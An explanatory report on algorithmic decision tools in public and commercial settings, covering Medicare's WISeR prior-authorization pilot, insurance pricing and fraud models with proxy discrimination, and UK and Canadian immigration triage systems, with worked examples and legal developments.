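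The deduction for poor quality is stronger than it looks, because it applies to all of a company's payments for the quarter. Suppose a company has 1,000 valid refusals worth $3.8 million and adds 100 wrong ones that nobody reverses. If its quality score falls by one band, it earns $3.97 million, which is more than if it had approved the 100 requests. If the score falls by two bands, it earns $3.76 million, which is less. Wrong refusals increase a company's earnings if they raise the number of paid refusals by more than 5.3% for a one-band fall, or 11.1% for a two-band fall. If a company is already in the lowest band, perhaps because it answers late, its deduction can't increase. CMS can also remove companies with a high rate of inaccurate decisions, which is probably the more serious threat, provided its audits find the mistakes.

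CMS treats a request made after the 120-day limit as new, so if the doctor wins approval in month five, the company can apparently keep its fee for the first refusal even though Medicare pays for the treatment.

None of this shows that any company has refused care to earn more. But Medicare's regular contractors do not have the same financial incentive to refuse it, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

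### What the released records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first 1,000 or so pages.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would have to start with software that lacked some functions and had not been fully tested. It blamed changing requirements and a lack of time to test the system with doctors. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, because CMS had decided not to delay the start. EFF reports that in April Innovaccer still had features to finish or test.

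CMS's correspondence with the companies became public in October. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article, describes complaints that CMS sent to four of the six between January and March:

| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility"; said it had fixed most of the causes |
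| Zyter, Arizona | Had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | Blamed a late start and technical faults; said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after a month's extension | None in the release |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters; questionable patterns of denials | None in the release |

CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer in February and threatened to withhold the company's payments. CMS later demanded one from Virtix for late decisions, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

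The longest wait EFF mentions is 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited for an answer. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

EFF also found that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more requests than it approved. In Medicare Advantage, approval rates often exceed 90%, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). The pilot covers different services, though, which CMS chose because it suspected that many requests for them would be unjustified.

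### Software, staffing or a rushed start

Much of the harm that doctors described would have happened even with perfect software. One respondent in Ohio had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number and was cancelling operations. Medicare's claims system generates that number after the regular contractor enters the request, so the delay is not evidence of how well Innovaccer's AI reads medical records. Unsent letters and a closed portal were also failures of the rollout. CMS had announced the pilot only six months before it began.

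The causes of the refusals are harder to identify. A company may refuse a request because the patient does not meet the criteria, or because the paperwork contains errors or lacks a document. Virtix's high refusal rate could therefore come from software that misreads records, clinicians who apply the criteria too strictly, or doctors' offices that have not learned what to send. Some of the refusals could also be justified. A doctor who received a blank letter could not tell which of these explanations applied.

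In early figures from Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, and a physician's review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had not passed initially. If this was the clinician's review that CMS requires before a refusal, Cohere's system was holding back many requests that met the criteria, and its physicians were correcting it. If doctors had first resubmitted the requests with better records, the main problem may have been missing paperwork. In either case, the 16% that remained refused could include mistakes.

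EFF asked for any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or hallucinations (false statements made up by a language model). EFF says little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on. Its accounts of the records include no error rate for any company's software or count of how often clinicians overruled it. CMS audits samples of the companies' decisions to calculate the quality scores, so it should be able to publish how often each company's decisions were wrong, although that would measure the software and the clinicians together. The released records also include eight pages of estimates by CMS's Office of the Actuary of the pilot's potential impact, but EFF doesn't describe the findings.

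There is better evidence on how much care patients received. In a research letter published in the medical journal JAMA in October, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the baseline in the first six months, and other listed services by 19.5%. Services that did not yet need approval showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. This makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall.

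But Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed, since a patient in a backlog in June counts as untreated. The comparison states had neither the software nor the new approval requirement, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of prior authorization itself. As with nH Predict, CMS could measure the AI's effect by withholding the software from a random half of the reviews.

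### The dispute in Congress

On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The health department had argued that its notice announcing WISeR was only guidance. GAO rejected that argument because the notice created new requirements for doctors and could affect whether Medicare paid their claims (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026).

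GAO's decision allowed opponents to seek a quick vote on repeal, but it did not stop the pilot. Democrats introduced resolutions in both chambers in May, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up its version. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that included a ban on funding for WISeR, but the bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. More than 60 members of Congress also asked CMS to end the pilot by 31 December.

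CMS says that audits, clinicians' reviews and the loss of payment after a successful appeal protect patients from improper refusals. It has also made some adjustments, such as delaying the pilot's start for two services, including deep brain stimulation. It planned to exempt doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and win approval for 90% of them. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reported that these exemptions would start in Washington state on 6 July, but that few doctors might qualify soon if approval rates resembled those in Texas.

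In early November the pilot was still operating in all six states. The temporary spending law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to cut off its funding, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. If WISeR survives, CMS may extend it to more states and services. An internal plan from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possibilities. Delaying these by several weeks could do far more harm than delaying a knee operation.

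## Insurance prices and fraud checks set by statistical model

nH Predict, PxDx and the WISeR companies' software come into play once a patient needs treatment. Car and home insurers also use models much earlier, to set the price of a policy, and again later, to pick out claims that might be fraudulent. A customer sees the price but can rarely find out how the insurer arrived at it. Unlike a patient whose claim fails, a customer who pays too much gets no letter of refusal to appeal.

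### From past claims to a price

An insurer uses its records of past policies to estimate how often each type of customer will claim and how much an average claim will cost. Suppose it estimates that 22-year-old drivers in an inner city make an average of 0.18 claims a year, at an average of £2,500 each. The expected claims cost is then £450 per driver. The insurer adds, say, 30% for expenses, reinsurance and profit, which brings the price to £585. Finally, it adjusts the price for commercial reasons, perhaps taking off £25 to undercut a rival on a comparison website. The driver pays £560 and cannot tell how much of it reflects risk.

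The traditional tool for the first step is a generalized linear model, which in insurance usually multiplies a base rate by one factor for each characteristic. The 0.18 might come from a table like this:

| Characteristic | Category | Claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | All drivers | 0.08 |
| Age | Under 25 | × 1.80 |
| | 25 to 69 | × 1.00 |
| Postcode | Inner city | × 1.25 |
| | Suburb | × 1.00 |

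American insurers file such factors with state regulators, and outsiders can study them. *Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), by the algorithm-auditing firm ORCAA, examines the factors that Illinois car insurers use for age, credit and ZIP code. A regulator who thinks a factor of 1.25 is too high can ask for the evidence and calculate how a lower one would change every customer's price.

Insurers increasingly use more flexible methods such as gradient boosting and neural networks, according to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025). A gradient-boosted model adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. One tree might split drivers by age, then by the age of the car, then by postcode. The multiplier for an inner-city postcode can therefore vary between customers, say 1.05 for a 50-year-old with a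 new car and 1.9 for a 22-year-old with an old one. If those combinations do differ in how many claims they produce, the trees will predict claims better than a table that gives each postcode the same multiplier for everyone.

A boosted-tree model with 500 trees of 16 end points each contains 8,000 numbers, and none of them is the effect of the postcode. An actuary can also put interactions into a generalized linear model, but has to choose each one, and each appears as an extra row in the model's table. A regulator can test boosted trees by changing the postcode for a set of sample customers and recording how the price changes, but won't know whether the sample missed a combination of customer details that matters.

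### Why leaving out a trait does not remove its effect

Suppose an insurer has two groups of customers, whose claims average 100 and 200 a year per person. The law forbids it to use group membership, so it deletes that column from its data and prices by postcode instead. In a postcode where 80% of customers belong to the costlier group, claims average 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180, so a model that uses only postcodes will predict 180. Prices then still partly reflect group membership, even if nobody intended it and the model is a simple table.

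Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2022) set out the problem and a correction in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, and restate both in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022). Let x stand for the characteristics an insurer may use, such as age and postcode, and d for the protected trait. The expected claims cost of a customer with both is μ(x, d). An insurer that ignores the trait in effect charges

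unawareness price = Σ over d of μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

where P(d | x) is the share of customers with characteristics x who belong to group d. The postcode affects this price in two ways, through any real effect on claims and through what it reveals about the group. The correction replaces the local share with P(d), the group's share of all customers:

discrimination-free price = Σ over d of μ(x, d) × P(d)

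In the example this gives 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. If the second postcode is the same size and 20% of its customers belong to the costlier group, the price there rises from 120 to 150. Now suppose heavy traffic in the first postcode adds 20 to everybody's expected claims. The corrected price keeps that difference and removes the rest:

| | First postcode | Second postcode |
|---|---|---|
| No traffic effect, unawareness price | 180 | 120 |
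| No traffic effect, corrected price | 150 | 150 |
| Traffic adds 20, unawareness price | 200 | 120 |
| Traffic adds 20, corrected price | 170 | 150 |

### Objections to the correction

To calculate μ(x, d), an insurer has to know which customers belong to which group. A company that never asks about ethnicity therefore cannot apply the correction or find out whether it needs one. Two methods partly solve this problem, but both still require somebody to collect the information. The four actuaries' neural network can learn from data in which only some customers have disclosed the trait. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* offers a method that needs only a privatised version of the trait, such as answers with random noise added.

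Competition is a harder problem. If one insurer charges 150 in both postcodes while a rival charges 180 in the first and 120 in the second, customers in the second postcode will move to the rival. The first insurer will attract customers from the first postcode, who cost 180 on average but pay 150. An insurer could hardly adopt the correction alone, so a regulator would have to impose it on the whole market.

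Some actuaries will also object that the corrected price departs from actuarial fairness, the traditional standard under which each premium equals the expected loss. The causal justification for the correction depends on how claims arise, and ethnicity does not itself cause them. If one group's claims cost more, the reason is probably something the insurer has not measured, such as longer commutes or a lack of off-street parking. Averaging over the groups makes the price less accurate because it discards whatever the postcode revealed about those causes. Even so, asking customers about mileage and parking is surely better than inferring them from who their neighbours are.

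The corrected prices can also add up to more or less than total claims. If claims in the first postcode cost 20% more for everyone, instead of a flat 20 more, the corrected prices are 180 and 150, while average claims are 216 and 120. The insurer then collects an average of 165 per customer and pays out 168. The four actuaries allow other weights in place of P(d), which can close this gap.

With the flat traffic cost, the costlier group still pays more on average, 166 against 154, because more of its members live in the first postcode. Removing proxies does not eliminate this difference, so anyone who objects to it wants a different remedy. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits the 2022 paper as the first to define direct and indirect discrimination mathematically, and proposes an alternative method that can handle several protected traits together.

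### Measured gaps in price

In 2022 the British charity Citizens Advice analysed 18,000 car insurance costs and announced a £280 "ethnicity penalty". It said that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the differences between postcodes. In The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, the Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity, and that two people in the same postcode who match on every other factor pay the same premium. That may well be true, but it only answers a charge of direct discrimination. In the example above, everyone in the first postcode pays 180, whatever their group.

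The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, later examined 6.1 million policies. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues matched each policy to census figures for a neighbourhood of 1,000 to 3,000 residents, then compared premiums after adjusting for the insurer's expected claims cost, the driver's age, the type of area and details of the policy. In Luton, where 43% of residents come from ethnic minorities, these adjustments reduced a gap of almost £300 to £28 on a premium of £627. The researchers could not explain the £28 with certainty because they did not have the insurers' full algorithms.

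This is good evidence against a large commercial mark-up on minority areas, but much weaker evidence about proxies, because the adjustment uses the insurers' own predictions. An insurer that expects claims of 180 in the first postcode and charges 180 would show no gap under this method, although 30 of the 180 comes from the postcode's ethnic mix. Comparing premiums with actual claims would not reveal this effect either, since those claims also average 180. The FCA would have needed the ethnicity of individual customers to find it, and the insurers had told the FCA that they do not collect this data.

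Citizens Advice's 2024 analysis, which Barakov and colleagues summarise, did have the ethnicity of 20,495 people who sought debt advice, but it had no data on claims or location. It estimated a price difference of £307 but could not separate ethnicity from risk. Researchers at the University of Bristol collected over 1,000 quotes for the same 40-year-old woman with the same hatchback, changing only her address. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025) reports that quotes in more deprived areas were 15–20% higher for reasons the researchers could not link to the risk factors they tested.

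American home insurance shows larger gaps. Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues (2026), in *Redlined*, a report by the Consumer Federation of America, compared 216,151 test quotes for an identical house and owner across nearly 33,000 ZIP codes:

| Largest group in the ZIP code | Average annual premium | Gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $3,184 | – | – |
| Black | $3,684 | 16% | 10% |
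| Hispanic | $4,134 | 30% | 11% |

The controls cover the state, environmental risk, the age and density of housing, and the frequency and size of claims. Unlike the FCA, the federation did not have each insurer's expected cost, so some of the remaining 10% or 11% may reflect risks it could not measure. In Michigan, without such controls, the gap for Black areas was 74%, or $1,768 a year.

Credit scores may matter as much as location. *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) finds that American homeowners with low credit pay 24% more than those with high credit for identical cover. An earlier study by the federation put the penalty at 99%, so the size of the effect is unsettled. Black and Hispanic consumers have lower scores on average, which makes credit another possible proxy for race. When Washington State banned the use of credit information, the link between score and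 price weakened considerably, so the boosted trees or tables still in use did not fully recreate it from other inputs.

### Fraud scores and *Huskey v. State Farm*

Insurers usually have less reliable data for fraud scores than for prices. An insurer knows what it paid on each past claim, but it knows about fraud only in the claims it investigated. Suppose 2% of claims in each of two groups are fraudulent, and investigators used to check a random 10% of claims from one group and 20% from the other. If they caught every fraudulent claim they checked, the records would show fraud rates of 0.2% and 0.4%. A model trained to predict recorded fraud would rate the second group as twice as risky and send still more of that group's claims for checking.

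Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners in Illinois, allege that State Farm's software has a similar effect. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company uses machine learning to separate straightforward "low touch" claims from complex or possibly fraudulent "high touch" ones, which take much longer. In March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off a row of four townhouses. Wynn and a white neighbour, both insured by State Farm, claimed on the same day for similar damage. Wynn says her claim took about three months longer than the neighbour's and that she had to deal with employees at least 50 times.

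The statistical evidence comes from a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Received payment within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Had to supply extra material | 46% | 64% |
| Needed three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

The 18-point gap in extra paperwork is probably real, but even if the respondents were a random sample, it could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 27 points. The survey cannot show that software caused the gap, because adjusters might treat claimants differently without any score, and the claims may have differed in size or type.

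State Farm denies the allegations. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not plausibly shown a discriminatory effect, that their claims did not fit the Fair Housing Act, and that a federal law protecting state insurance regulation barred those claims. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of the housing claims but let a third proceed. She found that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023).

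The two sides next disputed whether the software existed. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* reproduces a February 2024 order in which Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether State Farm had any such tools, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". He ordered the two sides to identify the tools first and leave class-wide claims data for a second phase. He rejected State Farm's proposal to look only at machine learning and AI, because simpler tools could also sort claims. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to compel it to disclose more. Discovery was still under way in February 2026, more than three years after the suit began, and no court has ruled on whether the software discriminates.

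### What supervisors require

Colorado has gone furthest towards requiring a test. Its rule covers algorithms and models that use external consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping patterns and telematics (records of how somebody drives). The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extends the rule, which first covered life insurance, to private car insurance and health plans, but not to home insurance. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that insurers must keep inventories of their data and models, monitor them for drift and give consumers meaningful information about adverse decisions. Insurers had to comply fully from 1 July 2026.

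Insurers in Colorado must also determine whether their models discriminate unfairly by race and remedy any discrimination that quantitative testing detects. But the state had not yet settled the standards for that testing, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). It still had not by June 2026, when it reissued a bulletin that excuses insurers from describing their tests in annual reports until it adopts the standards, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The state has therefore not told insurers which test to run or how large a gap between racial groups would count as unfair discrimination.

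The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate, issued a model bulletin in December 2023. In it, the NAIC reminds insurers that existing law applies to decisions they make with AI, and says it expects them to keep a written programme for governing their use of AI. The bulletin takes effect only in states that adopt it. According to Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*, the NAIC found in 2025 that 92% of health insurers used or planned to use AI and that nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias.

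Twelve states have since tried a questionnaire for examiners. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes its four parts, which cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that AI, the details of its high-risk systems and the data behind them. Industry trade groups heavily criticised the project before it began, according to Hilton's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records that by August 2026 the commissioners had renamed the questionnaire the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement and planned to consider adopting it in November. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) stresses that it is neither a certification nor a new law. Its most useful effect may simply be that an insurer that has to list its systems for an examiner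 will know whether it has a fraud-scoring tool.

The *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) from EIOPA, the European Union's insurance authority, tells national supervisors how to apply existing insurance law to AI and asks for controls in proportion to the risk. It deals with systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, so it covers most motor and home insurance. DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) notes that the opinion adds no new rules and interprets existing ones, including the EU's data protection law. That law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, which a supervisor would need to check whether postcode is acting as a proxy for ethnicity.

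## Sorting visa applicants and choosing enforcement targets

Insurers exclude ethnicity from their pricing but argue about how far postcodes act as a proxy for it. Immigration authorities can use nationality openly, because visa rules already differ by passport. Most of their software affects how closely an official examines an application, or which migrant's file comes up next, but does not itself grant or refuse anything. Its influence is therefore easy to miss in a decision that an official has signed.

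### Red, amber and green visa applications

Until August 2020 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, gave visa applications a red, amber or green rating before an official assessed them. It had done so since at least 2015, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). Much of the public information about this "streaming tool" comes from the people who sued over it. In Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, the barristers for the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, write that people with "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores. Officials then examined their applications more intensively and sceptically, took longer over them and were much more likely to refuse them.

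The higher refusal rate does not by itself show that the ratings did harm. If more applicants of a listed nationality lacked savings or a job to return to, officials would have refused more of them even without the ratings. The Home Office could have isolated the effect of the colour by giving the same files to two groups of officials, marked red for one group and green for the other.

Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office admitted having a list of countries more likely to count as a risk, but would not name them. After a lengthy process to learn how the tool worked, JCWI and Foxglove, the legal non-profit that represented it, found that some nationalities appeared to go straight into the high-risk group, according to the Digital Freedom Fund (2020), which supports lawsuits over digital rights. A rule like that can be explained in one sentence, so it was secrecy, rather than the mathematics,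 that kept applicants from understanding it.

JCWI asked for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. It argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). It also planned to compare the tool to checks at Prague Airport, where British officers had treated Roma travellers less favourably than others. The House of Lords ruled those checks unlawful in 2004, according to the immigration law service EIN. The comparison is imperfect because the officers in Prague discriminated by ethnicity, while the tool sorted by nationality, which British law lets ministers consider in some immigration decisions.

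On 3 August 2020 the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool until it had redesigned the process, and the change took effect four days later. The Home Office did not accept JCWI's allegations, and no court ruled on them. The Home Office planned to finish the redesign by 30 October and to assess how the interim process affected equality and data protection.

### How checks produce the evidence for more checks

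The charity JCWI argued that biased statistics on visas and enforcement helped to keep the same countries on the list, which it called a feedback loop, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 5% of each group break the rules. An authority suspects the first group and checks a random half of it, but only a tenth of the second group. It catches every violation among the people it checks.

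| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual violations | 50 | 50 |
| People checked | 500 | 100 |
| Recorded violations | 25 | 5 |
| Recorded violations per 100 people | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Recorded violations per 100 checks | 5 | 5 |

The first group looks five times as risky because the checks were uneven, the same problem that skewed the fraud records in the insurance example. If the authority divides next year's 600 checks in proportion to the recorded violations, it will again check 500 people from the first group and 100 from the second, and the new records will match the old ones. This policy does not increase the bias, but it never corrects it. If the authority spends all 600 checks on the group that looks riskier, it will record 30 violations there and none in the other group, so the other group will appear perfectly law-abiding.

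The records can even make the lower-risk group look riskier. If the second group's violation rate doubled to 10%, its 100 checks would find 10 violations, compared with 25 in the first group. Judged by these counts, the first group would still look two and a half times as risky, although it breaks the rules half as often.

An authority that knows how many people it checked in each group can divide the violations it recorded by that number, as in the last row of the table, and see that the groups have the same violation rate. This works only if it chose people at random within each group and if the violations it records do not depend on its suspicions. Visa refusals fail the second condition. If officials refuse 20% of red files and 10% of equally strong green files, the listed nationality still looks twice as bad after dividing refusals by applications. As with Marku's authority, admitting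 a random sample of applicants and counting who leaves would give a record that the rating cannot influence.

JCWI's account of the feedback loop is plausible, but the example shows only how it could work. Without the list and the number of checks behind each country's record, nobody outside the Home Office could measure how much the tool's earlier results had influenced its later ones.

### IPIC: rules that put a person on a list

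Another Home Office system, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), covers people already in the country. It searches the records of those who may be liable to detention or removal, and recommends a next step for an official to consider.

The Home Office described how the software works in its evidence for *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, on a request for documents. Each "business rule" includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and attaches a recommended action to those that remain. The Home Office runs the rule on the widest possible pool of records, managers narrow the results to suit current priorities, and the software returns them in order.

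The Home Office has redacted details of how it prioritises cases, but a hypothetical example shows the principle. Suppose a rule recommends that an official consider removing anyone who has exhausted their appeals, whose passport the Home Office holds, and who has no pending application. The rule matches 2,000 people. A manager who has seats on a flight to one country then filters the list by nationality and region, which moves 60 people to the top. None of this needs machine learning, and anyone who could read the rule and the filter could work out exactly why a person was on the list.

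Privacy International, a campaign group, pieced together the system's actual inputs from manuals that the Home Office disclosed after freedom of information requests. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* lists nationality, gender, date of birth, health, vulnerabilities, detention details and criminal convictions, as well as "associations data" that links people to others who have had contact with the criminal justice system. Managers can filter on ten criteria. The system's recommendations inform decisions on detention, removal, voluntary departure and denial of services.

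Privacy International argues that filtering by nationality may be direct discrimination. The Home Office can have practical reasons for it, since it can return people more easily to some countries than to others. But if managers choose nationalities by how many removals each produced last year, they will recreate the loop in the table above.

Even a clear rule gives a wrong result if the record is wrong. If a clerk has closed a woman's application by mistake, the invented rule will include her. Privacy International notes in *Automating the hostile environment* that the Home Office has listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status.

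More recent evidence comes from Helios, a separate system that the Home Office uses for border watchlists. When Helios replaced an older system in October 2024, border staff could no longer correct records themselves and had no dedicated way to report mistakes. In the first ten days they sent 87 requests to the old correction team, which could not change the records. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system a year later. By March 2026 staff had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. These figures, from the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, suggest how many mistakes can stay hidden while staff have no dedicated way to report them, though they do not measure IPIC's error rate.

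### What the official has to do

The Home Office's *IPIC Reporting and Offender Management (ROM) User Guide* (2023) describes a screen that lists recommended tasks, with separate tabs for those that staff have accepted, rejected or put on hold. Opening a task shows the person's name, reference numbers, date of birth, nationality and gender, next to buttons to accept the task, reject it or put it on hold.

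Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" towards acceptance.

The Home Office has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. Explanations for rejections could help it find faulty rules, and it says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for either choice. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in the main casework system before it takes effect. Even so, an official with a long queue saves time by accepting, and the department could remove that incentive by requiring a short reason for acceptances as well as rejections.

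The Home Office could also publish how often staff reject the recommendations under each rule. A high rejection rate would identify a bad rule, though a low one could mean either that the rule is good or that officials are careless. The department says it checks a random sample of data from its features or rules every year. Outsiders would learn more about IPIC's accuracy from the results of those checks than from the wording of the rules.

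### Does prioritising a case count as deciding it?

The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC makes no automated decisions, uses no trained model and does no profiling. It also said it does not use the rules to decide visa applications, removal directions, or bail and its conditions. But Privacy International says the training materials mention bail conditions, returns and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens kept their right to live in Britain after Brexit.

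These accounts may be compatible. The Home Office says that IPIC recommends which case an official should take forward, but not how to decide it, and the regulator accepted that distinction. But the distinction matters less to someone whose file would otherwise have sat untouched for years, because reaching the top of the list may lead to their removal. Similarly, nH Predict's forecast helped set the date on which a patient's coverage came up for review.

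The Home Office refused to release more detail, saying migrants could use it to make their cases look like a low priority. The requester replied that nobody could do this without knowing each factor's weight and being able to change it. In November 2024 the regulator sided with the Home Office, finding that disclosure "would be likely" to help people evade immigration controls.

The risk is real for conditions that people control. If everyone knew that a pending application took them off the invented list, some would apply just to delay removal. The risk is much smaller for conditions people cannot change, such as age or nationality, although publishing a nationality filter could reveal a planned operation. The risk does not justify withholding error rates, because knowing that staff rejected 30% of a rule's recommendations would not help anyone avoid being selected by it.

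### The GPS-tag review tool

The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) is for people on immigration bail who must wear a GPS ankle tag. Officials review each person's tag every three months. They used the tool for more than 1,700 of these reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

The tool calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time that a person must wear the ankle tag before moving to a non-fitted device. That device is less physically intrusive but requires the person to submit biometric information several times a day. At each review, the tool also recommends whether the person should keep the ankle tag or switch. If, hypothetically, a certain score required at least 12 months with the ankle tag, reviewers would have little to decide at three, six and nine months.

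The official can accept or reject the recommendation but, according to Privacy International, has no wider discretion. Its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists review forms consistent with this: one for keeping the monitoring in place, one for people suitable for a non-fitted device and one for people who already have a non-fitted device. An official who thought GPS tracking was no longer justified at all would apparently have to act outside the tool's usual options. Wilson Solicitors, a law firm that gave evidence for the complaint, also says the harm score does not appear to get meaningful human review.

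One input is whether the person has complied with bail. Privacy International found signs of an unpublished policy that treats any loss of contact with a tag as a breach. A flat battery or a fault could then count against the wearer in the same way as an attempt to disappear, and a wearer who does not know about the policy cannot offer an explanation.

According to Privacy International, the Home Office did not tell people subject to IPIC how it used the system. Tag wearers received some information about the EMRT, but it was uneven and incomplete. In response to freedom of information requests, the Home Office said it had stopped using the EMRT, but Wilson Solicitors produced evidence that it had not.

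The Home Office did not carry out a separate privacy assessment for the EMRT because it considered that the one for IPIC covered it. That is hard to reconcile with its own description of IPIC as a system that does no profiling and plays no part in setting bail conditions, because the EMRT scores each person and recommends a bail condition.

### The complaint to the regulator

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools. It argues that the Home Office gives migrants too little information, lacks a clear legal basis, collects more data than it needs and reuses data for purposes people would not expect. It also argues that human review is so limited that some decisions may in effect be fully automated, which data protection law restricts. It wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with the tools, or at least to make them comply with the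 law.

Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* recorded no outcome by the end of May 2026.

The ICO's 2024 ruling helps the Home Office somewhat, because it accepted that staff review every IPIC recommendation before a decision that affects a migrant. But that case was about whether to release documents, and it did not involve the EMRT. The complaints about missing information and the missing privacy assessment could also succeed even if the ICO is satisfied with the human review. In an earlier case about GPS tagging, the ICO found that the Home Office had failed to assess how intrusive continuous tracking would be.

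### Canada's visa triage and Chinook

Canada uses a learned model for part of the job that the British streaming tool did. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began sorting online visitor-visa applications from China and India in 2018, and extended the system to all applications from outside Canada in 2022. The model sorts applications into tiers using rules drawn from past applications. For the most straightforward tier, the system can approve the applicant's eligibility, which includes whether the visit is genuine and whether the applicant can afford it. An officer still checks whether the applicant is barred for reasons such as security or crime. Officers assess all other applications in full.

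IRCC emphasises that the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal. That removes the most obvious danger, but sorting can still affect the applicants it leaves for officers to decide. Suppose officers should approve 8,000 of 10,000 applications, and the system approves 4,000 of those. Officers then see 6,000 files, 2,000 of which they should refuse, so the share of weak applications they see rises from 20% to 33%. An officer who knows this may become more sceptical of every remaining applicant, including the 4,000 who should get a visa.

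The model is also trained to predict officers' past decisions, since those are what the old files record. If officers used to doubt applicants from one region without good reason, fewer people from that region will qualify for quick approval. IRCC has published an impact assessment and a general account of the tiers, which is far more than the Home Office volunteered about its colour ratings. IRCC keeps the detailed rules confidential to prevent gaming. Secrecy is only part of the reason the system is opaque, because even someone with the full list of rules would need to test the model to learn which combinations of facts make quick approval more likely.

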